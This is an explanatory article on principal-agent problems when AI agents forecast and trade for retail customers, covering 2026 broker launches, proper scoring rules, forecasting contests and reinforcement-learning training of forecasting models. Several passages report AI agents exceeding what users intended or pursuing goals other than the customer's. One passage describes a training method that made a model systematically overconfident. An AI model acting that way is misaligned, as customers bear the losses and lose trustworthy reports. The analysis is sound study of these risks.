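# Principal-agent problems in delegated forecasting and trading by automated agents

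## The basic problem of delegating forecasts and trades

The principal–agent problem arises when one person or firm, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, who may want something different and whose conduct the principal cannot fully observe. Economists analyzed it in relationships between insurers and the people they insure, employers and staff, and investors and money managers. Forecasting and trading are prone to this problem. People usually buy a forecast or hire a trader because they know less than the agent, and luck can hide the quality of the work for years. In 2026 several brokers began letting ordinary customers delegate this work to AI software.

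Robinhood, an American retail broker, offers one such arrangement. A customer opens a separate account, deposits money in it and connects an AI system such as Claude or ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI programs use outside services. The customer then types a request, and the samples in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* range from a simple rule (buy $100 of a stock whenever it drops 2% or more in a day) to an open-ended task (read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain). The AI system can read the positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can trade only in the separate one. It can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask.

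Suppose the customer deposits $2,000, picks the open commission and waives approval. By evening the account holds nine stocks. The customer cannot tell from the list of purchases how many companies the system compared, whether its figures were current, or how large a loss its analysis allowed for.

### The terms

When an AI system makes a forecast or places a trade for a person or firm, that customer is the *principal* and the system is the *agent*. In the same way, an economist who sells recession forecasts to a bank is the bank's agent, and a manager who invests a pension fund's money is the fund's agent.

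Delegation creates a principal-agent problem only when there are both conflicting incentives and private information, according to *The Principal–Agent Problem in Finance* (Shah, 2014), a literature review for the CFA Institute Research Foundation. The review gives the example of a store owner who hires a manager. If the manager is her husband and has the same incentives as she does, she doesn't need to monitor him. If the manager has different incentives but cameras and network logs show her everything he does, she can write a large penalty for idleness into the contract.

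Private information comes in two forms. In *hidden action* (moral hazard), the agent does something the principal cannot observe. For example, an analyst might copy the consensus estimate and bill for original research, or a fund manager might take on extra risk after one reporting date and unwind it before the next. In *hidden information* (adverse selection), the agent knows something the principal does not, such as its own skill or its true belief. For example, an economist might believe the chance of recession is 40% but tell the client 25%, or a fund manager might use last year's return to attract new clients, knowing that it came from one lucky position.

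At the launch, Robinhood (2026) promised customers a push notification for every trade and a live feed of the agent's activity, so they can see the orders. The work behind an order remains hidden. A customer who sees only that the agent bought a stock knows no more about that work than the client of a human manager does.

The principal and agent may also both know afterwards what happened but be unable to prove it in court. Shah mentions this problem, called non-verifiability, in a footnote. A forecaster's spoken "probably" and a spoken trading instruction both have this problem. Software leaves better records. Robinhood, for example, says its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did.

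A *contract* sets out in advance what the agent may do and what it will receive, in terms that both sides can check. A forecaster's contract might pay $500 a forecast, less a deduction that grows with the error. A fund manager's contract commonly combines a fee on assets with a share of the gains. Shah traces the limits of such contracts to work on insurance by Michael Spence and Richard Zeckhauser in 1971. An insurer that can observe what the insured person does can attach a payment to each action, which removes the conflict. But if the insurer sees only a signal that those actions partly determine, it has to accept a second-best contract, because it cannot both spread risk completely and give the right incentives. Anyone who hires a trader faces the same problem. A flat fee gives the trader no reason for effort. Pay tied to profit does, but it also makes the trader's income depend on market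 movements that no effort could have changed.

*Limited liability* means that the agent shares in gains but cannot be made to pay for losses beyond some limit. A tipster who earns a bonus for each correct call and loses nothing for a wrong one does best by making many calls, whatever their quality. Similarly, a trading manager who keeps 20% of gains and bears no losses may consider a bet with a 40% chance of winning $100 and a 60% chance of losing $100. The bet loses $20 on average, but the manager expects to make $8 (40% of $20) and the client expects to lose $28. An AI agent has no money of its own, so the customer bears the whole loss, as Robinhood's terms also provide.

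That $28 is an *agency cost*, the amount the principal loses because the agent's choices differ from those the principal would want. Without the agent, the client would have declined the bet and lost nothing. Agency costs in forecasting are harder to see because they arise in the decisions based on the forecast. If a forecaster believes that demand has a 60% chance of rising but reports 90% because bold calls attract clients, a firm may build a warehouse twice the size it needs, and the money wasted is the agency cost of the exaggeration.

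### How a forecast differs from a trade

A probability forecast can be scored as soon as the outcome is known. One common measure, the Brier score, is (p − x)², where p is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The score does not depend on the forecaster's wealth or taste for gambling. A single score shows little, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten, but over several hundred separate forecasts most of the luck averages out.

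A trade combines a forecast with a decision about size. For example, a contract might cost 60 cents and pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Anyone who puts the chance above 60% expects to profit from buying it, but how much to buy depends on their appetite for risk. The Kelly rule, a standard formula for making wealth grow fastest over many repeated bets, stakes a share (q − m)/(1 − m) of the trader's wealth, where q is the trader's estimate of the event's probability and m is the price in dollars.

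Two traders, Anna and Ben, have $10,000 each. Anna believes the chance is 65% and follows the rule in full, which gives a stake of 0.05/0.40, or 12.5% of her money. Ben believes it is 70%, for which the rule gives 25%, but he is cautious and stakes half of that, also 12.5%. Each therefore spends $1,250, gaining about $833 if the event happens and losing the full stake if it does not. Their trading records are identical either way, but their Brier scores differ. If the event happens, Anna scores 0.1225 and Ben scores 0.09. If it does not, Anna scores 0.4225 and Ben scores 0.49. A run of scored forecasts would eventually show which of them judges probabilities better, but their profits on trades like this one would not, however many they made.

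Results in real accounts are even harder to interpret. Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor, told the Wall Street Journal that an agent trading options for him had helped grow an account from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months. One trade, in two options contracts on the chip maker Micron Technology, returned more than 500%. The agent may have found something useful in the data it scans on large options orders, or it may have taken a lot of risk in a period when risky trades did well. The account balance doesn't show which. A loss doesn't prove that a trade was a mistake, either. A client who buys protection against a crash loses the premium in every year without one, but may have been right to buy it each time.

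Delegating trades therefore gives the agent more discretion than delegating forecasts. A customer who asks an AI system for the case for and against a stock, another of Robinhood's sample requests, still makes the decision and applies their own tolerance for loss. If the customer instead asks the system to build the portfolio, it must also judge how much loss to accept, unless the *mandate* (the goals, limits and instructions given to the agent) specifies this.

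### Three kinds of automated agent

Unlike a human agent, who already has their own goals, software gets its goals from whoever builds and instructs it. How it gets them depends on the kind of software.

A fixed-rule trading program follows the rule its programmer wrote, such as buying $100 of a stock whenever the price falls 2% in a day. The program contains no representation of profit or of the customer's welfare. The rule's purpose was only in the programmer's mind, so the program will keep buying when the rule no longer serves that purpose, for instance while the company slides into bankruptcy.

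A system trained by reinforcement learning gets its goal from a *reward function*, which scores its behaviour. The system acts in a real or simulated market and receives a reward after each step. An algorithm then adjusts the system's parameters so that actions leading to higher total reward become more frequent. If the reward is the day's return r, training favours a strategy that earns slightly more on average over one that is much safer. A developer who wants caution has to build it into the reward, for example by using r − λr², where λ sets how heavily the reward penalises large swings. Choosing λ amounts to choosing the client's appetite for risk, and the developer may do so without ever meeting the client.

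An LLM agent is a large language model connected to tools, here market data and order entry, that acts over many steps. Its developer first trains the model to predict text, then to follow instructions and complete tasks. The agent's goal in a given account comes mostly from the customer's request, any standing instructions from the platform, and the data it is given. Colin Edsman, a hairstylist and stay-at-home father described in the same Wall Street Journal article, runs three Claude agents at Robinhood. The one he named Alex scans the market for promising stocks and funds, Sarah checks open positions before the close, and Elena writes a weekly performance report. They differ in the tasks he has given them. Instructions do not remove the tendencies a model acquires in training, and whether such a system responds to anything like an incentive is disputed.

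The categories can overlap in use. A customer may ask a flexible system, such as an LLM agent, to carry out a fixed rule, and the system can misread the rule when placing an order.

### Three causes of a bad result

Suppose the $2,000 account from the opening case falls by 30%. Bad luck may be the only cause, since a sound portfolio of small companies can lose that much in a poor quarter. If bad luck is not the cause, there are three other possible explanations.

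The agent may have pursued a goal other than the principal's. For example, a human manager buys volatile stocks because the fee rises with gains but doesn't fall with losses. An AI model might similarly choose companies with a good story if its training favoured answers that people find exciting.

The mandate may have been badly stated. The customer asked for little-known companies but didn't say how much to put in any one of them, so the agent was following its instructions when it put 60% in a single stock.

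Or the agent may have had the right goal and clear instructions but made a mistake, such as using last year's revenue for this year's or confusing two ticker symbols.

These causes call for different fixes: a change in pay, training or the agent itself; a better-written mandate; or better data and checking. Adding detail to the instructions does little for a model that misreads them. Warnings about AI trading tend to mix the causes. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lists agents that exceed what the user intended, general-purpose agents without the knowledge for complex financial work, and poorly tuned reward functions that push agents towards harmful decisions. Lack of knowledge leads to mistakes, but a poorly tuned reward function is harder to classify because it depends on whose instructions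 count as the mandate. The developer who wrote the function has stated the mandate badly, while the customer, who never saw it, has an agent that pursues something other than what the customer asked for.

Evidence on AI investment advice often does not show why the models gave that advice. The Wall Street Journal article cites a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in which AI models, asked for a general investment strategy, recommended concentrated portfolios, highly valued stocks and the companies with the most media coverage. Their recommendations did not appear to beat passive benchmarks. The cause could be training on text that mentions famous companies more often, a request that left out diversification, or poor judgement. Repeating the exercise with an explicit limit on concentration would help narrow this down, because if the models kept breaching the limit, the wording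 of the original request could not be the whole explanation.

### The spread of agent trading in 2026

Moomoo, a trading platform, opened agent trading to its customers in April 2026. Neil McDonald, its US chief executive, estimated that agents could carry out some 20% of its trading volume by the end of the year, though his company sells the product. Robinhood followed on 27 May. Semafor called the launch a first of its kind for retail investors, though Moomoo's came a month earlier. Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) described a separate account, as the company did. The beta version covered only shares, and Robinhood let customers in gradually. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* reported that Robinhood later added options and crypto, and named Webull, Public and eToro among the platforms with related services. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency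 exchange, introduced Coinbase for Agents in June.

Until the autumn, Robinhood customers who wanted to use an AI agent had to connect an outside system. On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which customers set up in the app by choosing a model from OpenAI or another laboratory. By default customers must approve each trade, but they can turn this requirement off. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, treated the product as already released, while the company's post described it as coming soon. It was in the app by the third-quarter earnings call on 27 October, though chief executive Vlad Tenev described the in-app features as still at an early stage, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call. At the end of October Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, still listed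 trading on a schedule or around the clock as a coming feature.

Most Robinhood customers who have tried an agent appear to have trusted it with little money. By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts, and agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account, but looking up a price counts as a use, so the figure is a poor measure of trading. On the October call, Tenev put the assets in these accounts at more than $250 million, or roughly $1,700 per account if the number of accounts had not changed since September. Robinhood (2026) reported 28.7 million funded customers and $395.9 billion in platform assets at the end of September, so about one customer in 190 had an agentic account, and these accounts held between 0.06% and 0.07% of the assets.

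On 11 November, Coinbase gave customers more ways to limit an agent's losses: a ceiling on each trade, a cap on the total an agent can trade in 24 hours, and an automatic stop to trading once the portfolio has fallen by a percentage the customer sets, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). The stop applies whether the agent has misread its instructions or followed bad ones, but it can also halt a sound strategy during an unlucky week. Access to agentic trading has also widened. When Robinhood launched in May, ChatGPT's own financial features could analyse a user's accounts but could not trade. By 24 November, Coinbase was bringing trading to ChatGPT, according to Benzinga's *Coinbase Brings Trading to ChatGPT. Is Robinhood Facing a New Rival?* (2026).

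## Paying a forecaster for accuracy

A contract that pays a forecaster a fixed sum, minus a deduction that grows with the error, can reward honesty or exaggeration, depending on how the deduction grows. Suppose a bank pays an economist $500 for the probability of a recession, minus $500 times the distance between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the recession comes and 0 if it does not. She believes the chance is 70%. If she reports 70%, she expects to lose 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 of the $500, or $210. If she reports 100%, she loses nothing if the recession comes and all $500 if it does not, so she expects to lose $150. She therefore expects to earn $60 more by reporting 100% than by reporting what she believes.

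### Scores that make honesty pay

Squaring the distance removes the temptation. The deduction is then $500 times the Brier score, and a forecaster who believes p and reports r has an expected score of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event, and the report doesn't affect it. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when r = p. If the economist believes the probability is 70% but reports 90%, she adds 0.2² = 0.04 to her expected score and lowers her expected pay by $20.

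*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a score as *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper. For a reported probability r, the logarithmic score is ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not. For a forecaster who believes the probability is 70%, the expected losses are as follows.

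| Report | Distance | Squared distance (Brier) | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | unlimited |

The two proper scores, Brier and logarithmic, differ most near certainty. If a forecaster gives 99% to an event that fails to happen, the Brier score is 0.98, and raising the forecast to 99.9% only increases it to 0.998. The logarithmic loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9 between the same two forecasts and has no upper limit. A client cannot collect an unlimited loss from a forecaster with limited liability, so the logarithmic score in its pure form cannot be used to set pay, though it can still be used to grade forecasts.

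There are infinitely many other proper scores, all constructed in the same way. Let G(p) be the expected payment to an honest forecaster with belief p. If the payment is 1 minus the Brier score, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), a U-shaped curve with its lowest point, 0.75, at p = 0.5. Each report r corresponds to the straight line that touches this curve at r. The forecaster receives the line's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it does not, so her expected payment is the line's height at her true belief p. A line that touches a convex curve never rises above it, so she does best by reporting p, whose line meets the curve at p. If her belief is 70%, reporting 90% gives her an expected payment of 0.75 instead of 0.79, the same 0.04 difference found above.

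According to Liu and Saona's *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), the statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that every proper score for a finite number of outcomes comes from a convex function in this way, and Gneiting and Raftery extended the result to general probability spaces in 2007. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes an earlier version by McCarthy from 1956. The client can choose which convex function to use. The result also assumes that the report does not affect the outcome, which may be false when the client acts on the forecast.

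### Paying for research

A proper score gives the economist a reason to report what she believes, but she may know very little. Suppose anyone would put the chance of recession at 50%, and a study of credit data would move her belief to 80% or 20% with equal chance. Her expected Brier score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 without the study and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 with it, whichever way the study comes out. The improvement of 0.09 is worth $45 to her under the $500 contract, so she will not do a study that costs her $60, even if it would save the bank thousands. She will honestly report 50%, and the bank cannot distinguish her from a colleague who did the work and found the evidence evenly balanced.

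A larger stake would solve the problem but cost the bank more. The stake has to exceed $667 to make the $60 study worthwhile, and at that stake the economist would still collect $500 for doing nothing and reporting 50%. If she could owe money, the bank could subtract a fixed sum from every payment without changing her incentives. Limited liability rules this out because the worst report already pays zero.

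In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) asked which proper score gives the most reason to do research when every payment must lie between zero and a fixed cap. Their answer is a bet. With a prior of 50%, a report above 50% pays the full cap if the event happens, a report below 50% pays the full cap if it doesn't, and a wrong report pays nothing. A forecaster who does the study wins 80% of the time instead of 50%, which raises the expected payment by 0.30 of the cap, compared with 0.09 under the Brier score. With a $500 cap, the economist would now do any study costing less than $150.

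If the prior is not 50%, the two sides of the bet need different prizes. For an event with a 10% prior and a cap of $1,000, the "yes" side can pay $1,000 if the event happens and the "no" side $111 if it does not. Either bet is worth about $100 on average to someone who has done no research, so that person gains nothing by choosing one side over the other.

The bet works because of the shape of the curve G. The gain from research is the average height of G at the beliefs that research can lead to, minus its height at the prior. While the Brier score spreads the curve's bend evenly over all beliefs, the bet puts the whole bend at the prior. This makes the curve a V, so any movement away from the prior earns as much as the cap allows.

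The bet has two drawbacks. First, it pays the same for a report of 60% as for one of 90%, so the forecaster has no reason to say how confident she is. Li and colleagues point out that slightly bending the arms of the V makes honesty strictly best again and keeps almost all of the incentive. The penalty for a careless number is then tiny, though. Second, the client must know the prior. For a client who does not, Li and colleagues proved that the Brier score's worst case is within a constant factor of the best that any such score can guarantee.

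Forecasters often answer several questions at once, and averaging their scores gives them less incentive to do research than other scoring rules can. Li and colleagues found that, when research is as likely to move each belief up as down, the best rule scores the forecaster only on the question where her research surprised her most. In *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022) studied a forecaster who decides how much work to put into each of several tasks. They found that one of two simple designs always comes within a constant factor of the optimum, though which one works better depends on the case. The first adds up separate scores and caps the total, and the second pays a single prize for reports that clear a threshold.

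A forecaster can usually choose how much research to do. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) models this choice with a coin whose bias the forecaster doesn't know. She has to forecast tomorrow's flip, and today she can flip the same coin as often as she likes at a fixed cost per flip. After n flips with k heads, she puts the chance of heads at (k + 1)/(n + 2). Each extra flip moves this estimate less than the one before, and the value of a flip falls roughly as 1/n². She stops when that value drops below the cost. When flips cost little relative to the stake, the number of flips grows with the square root of the stake and her error shrinks with the fourth root, so a client who wants to halve the error has to multiply the stake by sixteen.

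Neyman and colleagues also compared scores at equal average pay. They found that the expected error is about 10% above the achievable minimum under the Brier score and about 3% above it under the logarithmic score, so the choice of score appears to matter far less than Li and colleagues found. The results differ partly because Neyman and colleagues let the forecaster lose money. They hold the average payment fixed and set the pay for an uninformed 50% forecast at zero, so a forecaster who leans the wrong way owes money, and one with no money to lose cannot accept the terms.

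For forecasts of a quantity, such as next year's inflation rate, Wu (2024), in *Incentivizing Information Acquisition*, found the condition under which an optimal contract pays the forecaster the whole budget if the report is close enough to the outcome and nothing otherwise. Clients may also be unsure how good their forecaster is. In Osband's (1989) *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*, the client can verify neither the forecaster's cost of research nor the precision gained from it. Osband found that competition between forecasters tended to be worth much more than contracts that lead forecasters to sort themselves by expertise.

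### Forecasters who dislike risk

The argument for proper scores assumes that forecasters care only about their average payment. Liu and Saona give an example in which an analyst earns 100 times (1 − Brier score) for a forecast of whether a project will succeed. The analyst believes the chance is 75%. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. A report of 50% pays 75 in either case. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 50% to get the certain 75, and keep the information private.

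Milder risk aversion causes a smaller distortion. For instance, an analyst whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment would report about 69%. The forecast still shifts towards the middle, and it looks appropriately cautious to the client.

If the client knows the analyst's attitude to risk, the client can correct for it by choosing payments whose utility to the analyst, rather than whose dollar amount, is a proper score. Liu and Saona derive such payments for exponential utility, a standard model in which risk aversion does not change with wealth. They also find that the contract giving the most incentive for research still has its kink at the prior, and that its payments depend only on the prior and the degree of risk aversion. Risk aversion does not always discourage research. In their example, the analyst bets on success or failure for a prize of 1, and research moves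 the analyst's estimated probability of success from 50% to either 75% or 25%. A risk-neutral analyst would pay up to 0.25 for the research and a moderately risk-averse one up to 0.263, presumably because the research also makes the payment safer. This amount falls towards zero for an extremely risk-averse analyst.

Clients seldom know how risk-averse the people they hire are. Liu and Saona proved that very few contracts with fixed payments make honesty optimal at every degree of risk aversion. Leaving aside reports of complete certainty, such a contract either pays the same whatever the analyst reports or pays more when the outcome the analyst called more likely occurs than when it doesn't. It can therefore reveal whether the analyst's belief is above or below 50%, but not by how much.

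A lottery avoids this limit. The client offers a single prize of $500 and sets the chance of winning it at 1 minus the Brier score. The analyst with a belief of 75% wins with probability 0.8125 after an honest report and 0.75 after reporting 50%. With only one prize, even the most cautious analyst prefers the higher chance of winning. For this to work, the prize must be worth the same to the analyst in either outcome, which is doubtful for someone who expects to lose their job in the recession they are forecasting. Analysts must also work out their overall chance of winning when the lottery's odds depend on an uncertain event, and researchers disagree about how well people do this. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) mentions this debate and judges that the evidence on the whole favours lotteries.

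### Contests

Few organisations pay forecasters by their scores; instead, they rank forecasters and reward the top. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its best 2% the title of superforecaster and a paid trip to a conference, and Netflix offered $1 million for the best prediction of its users' film ratings. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) observe in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is cheaper to administer. But it also encourages forecasters to report more extreme forecasts.

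In one example, two forecasters compete for a prize that goes to the better score. One believes an event has an 80% chance and the other believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so she believes her chance of the prize rises to 80%. Under a Brier payment, the same exaggeration would have reduced her expected payment by only 0.15², or about 0.02 of the stake. Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed this contest in 2007 for forecasters who value both their score and a bonus for coming first. They found that the more extreme report was typically the better strategy when the goal was to come first.

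Competition can also distort forecasts of quantities. Suppose three forecasters compete to be closest to a figure that they know is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three report the average, 0.5, each wins a third of the time, but if one of them reports slightly less, she wins almost half the time.

Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. He said he built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. The organiser therefore got a winning entry that he had not designed to be as accurate as possible, and he had spent part of his effort studying the other contestants.

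Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a deterministic rule for choosing the winner can make honesty strictly best for everyone. Their alternative is a lottery in which accuracy improves the odds. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score or any other proper score between 0 and 1. A forecaster cannot influence the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score, and honesty does that. In the example above, the forecaster who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and 49.4% if she reports 95%.

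Those figures also show the scheme's weakness, which is that it picks the winner almost at random. Even a perfect forecaster never has more than a 2/n chance of winning. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues therefore run a separate lottery on each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100%, but it can do so slowly. If one of two forecasters has an average Brier score 0.02 better than the other's, she wins each lottery about 51% of the time and needs nearly 7,000 questions for a 95% chance of the prize. The scheme also guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe that news about one question is irrelevant to the others. Questions about interest rates, recessions and share prices do not meet that condition.

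Exaggeration does not always harm the client. According to Witkowski and colleagues, a 2013 study by Lichtendahl and co-authors found that when forecasters share some information and hold some privately, a simple average of their forecasts can be more accurate if they report strategically than if they report honestly. But there are better ways to combine forecasts than a simple average, and these can make use of honest reports. A client who relies on a single winner does not get the correction that comes from combining forecasts.

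### Training a language model on the score

A developer can use a proper score as the reward when training a language model by reinforcement learning. Earlier projects mostly gave the model prepared articles and asked for a probability at a single date. Their training rewarded reporting a probability but not searching for evidence. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do both.

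Ye and colleagues started with GLM-4.5-Air, a publicly available language model released in July 2025, and used 1,028 questions from the prediction market Polymarket with forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026. The model could not have memorised the answers, because every outcome came after its release. For each question it made forecasts at several dates, 3,965 in all. At each date it could search and read only news published by then, and could run calculations before it gave a probability for every possible answer. The reward was the negative of the multi-outcome Brier score, with small penalties for badly formatted output. This score adds the squared errors over all answers and runs from 0 to 2. For a yes-or-no question it is twice the score used above.

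Their analysis divides a forecast's shortfall into two parts. The *information gap* is the loss from not finding evidence that was available on the date. The *reporting gap* is the loss from giving a probability other than the one supported by the evidence the forecaster found. In the recession example, suppose the public record contains the credit study and so supports either 80% or 20%. A model that misses the study has grounds only for 50%, so the information gap is 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale. If it then reports 70%, the reporting gap is 0.04, and its expected score is 0.13 worse than the best possible. In a human forecaster, the two gaps would correspond to skipped research and a misreported belief, but a model's reporting gap may instead be poor judgement of how much the evidence proves.

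Ye and colleagues tested the system on questions from March to May 2026. On Forecast-Dojo, a benchmark from an overlapping group of researchers, training lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 (lower is better) and raised the share of questions on which the model's top choice was right from 41.6% to 50.5%. Giving every answer an equal probability scores 0.771 there, only slightly worse than the untrained model. On FutureX, a benchmark from a different group, the score fell from 0.612 to 0.528. The trained model came close to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger general model, which scored 0.624 on Forecast-Dojo and 0.497 on FutureX with the same tools.

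To find out which gap had narrowed, Ye and colleagues saved the articles the model retrieved before and after training and gave both sets to several models that could not search. All of these models forecast better with the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models were given the same articles, the trained model did better by about 0.06, so better reporting accounts for roughly four-fifths of the improvement in this test. More than half of that reporting advantage, 0.035, remained when neither model saw any articles, which suggests that much of what the model learned was how confident to be in general.

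The reward used to train OpenForecaster, a competing system, did not cover research, because its developers trained it on fixed sets of articles. A version built on the same base model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, against 12.4 for the untrained model. Its Brier score was worse than the untrained model's on Forecast-Dojo but better on FutureX. Ye and colleagues consider the training on fixed articles the likely cause. AlphaBet's notebook, which carried notes from one forecast date to the next, did not improve its scores. Ye and colleagues suspect a similar reason, since the training scored each date separately and gave the notes no credit for helping later forecasts.

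The training algorithm can also undermine the incentive for honest reporting that a proper score creates. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average is harmless, but dividing by the standard deviation gives less weight to outcomes under which the attempts' scores vary more. If the evidence supports 70% and the attempts cluster around that figure, their Brier scores vary more than twice as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. The division therefore reduces the influence of cases where the event doesn't happen, and training pulls the reports towards about 84%. As the reports rise, the target moves closer to 100%.

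Ye and colleagues trained versions with and without the division. With the division, both the Brier and the logarithmic scores got steadily worse during training, while the model picked the right answer about as often as before. The model had become overconfident, much like a contestant playing for first place, even though it was rewarded with a proper score. A developer who checked only how often the top answer was right would have missed the problem.

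On the Forecast-Dojo questions, even the best version's average logarithmic score was 0.399 lower than the crowd's, so it typically gave the eventual outcome about two-thirds of the probability the crowd did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.364 lower than the crowd. On this evidence, a client who used either model's probabilities to bet against the crowd would usually have been relying on the less accurate forecast.

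## Forecasts that decide what happens next

A proper score makes honesty the forecaster's best choice as long as the score is all she gets from her report. That condition often fails when the client acts on the forecast, because the forecaster may care what the client does. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the town park or a private banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if the mayor books it.

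Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast is 50% or more, the kickback is $50, and the forecaster's pay is $500 times (1 − Brier score). If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 40%, reporting 50% lowers her expected pay by 0.1² × $500, or $5, and brings in $50. Reporting 50% earns her more than an honest forecast whenever she believes the chance is between about 18% and 50%, so the mayor will book the hall for many weekends that are likely to be dry.

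Boutilier proposes subtracting the forecaster's stake from her pay. If the mayor deducts $50 whenever the ceremony goes to the hall, this cancels the kickback and leaves only the score. Boutilier proved that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for a forecaster with a stake in the decision is a proper score minus whatever she gains from that decision. She doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold in advance, only that the deduction will apply. Keeping the threshold secret without making a deduction weakens the temptation to misreport but doesn't remove it.

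The deduction can also drive the forecaster away. If the kickback is $400 and the mayor deducts all of it, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 50% expects to end up with $375. If she thinks the mayor would book the hall without any forecast, she earns more by staying silent and collecting the $400. To ensure that she takes part, the mayor would have to add $25 to every payment. Boutilier therefore advises decision-makers to consult experts whose interests match their own, or whose stake is small compared with the value of the decision.

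The mayor must also know the size of the kickback. If it is $60 and the mayor deducts $50, the remaining $10 makes a false report profitable when the forecaster's belief is within 14 percentage points of the threshold. Boutilier derived general limits on the damage from such errors. The damage to the mayor tends to be small, because the two venues are almost equally good near the threshold.

### Options the client does not take

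The mayor's choice of venue does not affect whether it rains, so the mayor can always score the forecast. In many other decisions, the decision-maker sees only what happens under the option chosen. In 2010 the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed that a forecaster can gain by lying in such cases, even if she has no stake in the decision. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) adapted Othman and Sandholm's example to the Brier score in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

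Suppose a company will launch whichever of two products has the higher forecast chance of meeting its sales target. The forecaster believes the chance is 50% for product A and 25% for product B. If she reports these numbers, the company launches A and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she instead reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the company launches B and her expected score improves to 0.19. Her false forecast for A is never scored, because the company doesn't launch A.

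The expected Brier score is the sum of a misreporting penalty, (r − p)², and a second term, p(1 − p). A forecaster who cannot influence events can reduce only the first. This forecaster can also reduce the second, by steering the company towards the product whose result is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that no score that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the company always picks the option with the best forecast.

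Chen and co-authors showed in 2011 that the company can restore the forecaster's incentive to be honest by giving every option some chance of being chosen. Suppose it launches the product with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and divides the forecaster's pay by the probability of launching the product it chose. She is then paid ten times as much for her forecast of the less likely product, but only a tenth as often. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) explains that the probabilities cancel, so her expected pay no longer depends on which product her forecasts favour. With $500 at stake on each product, reporting 20% for A instead of the 50% she believes lowers her expected pay by 0.3² × $500, or $45, however much it raises B's chance of being launched.

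This honesty requires the company to sometimes launch the product it expects to do worse. If meeting the target is worth $1 million, launching B one time in ten costs $25,000 on average. A smaller chance also works, since according to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) forecasters need only trust that every option has some chance of being chosen. At 1%, the average cost falls to $2,500, but the payment for a forecast about B can then reach $50,000. Hudson also objects in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random, and that they may not know the exact probability they give to each option.

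Two other remedies let the company choose the better product every time. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking for forecasts of something the company can observe whichever product it chooses. The company might survey customers about both products and score forecasts of the survey results, though this helps only if the results predict sales well. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) considers experts who report at the same time, without seeing the reports that the scheme will judge them against. Under certain conditions, their own uncertainty about the decision gives them the incentive to report honestly that the lottery would otherwise provide.

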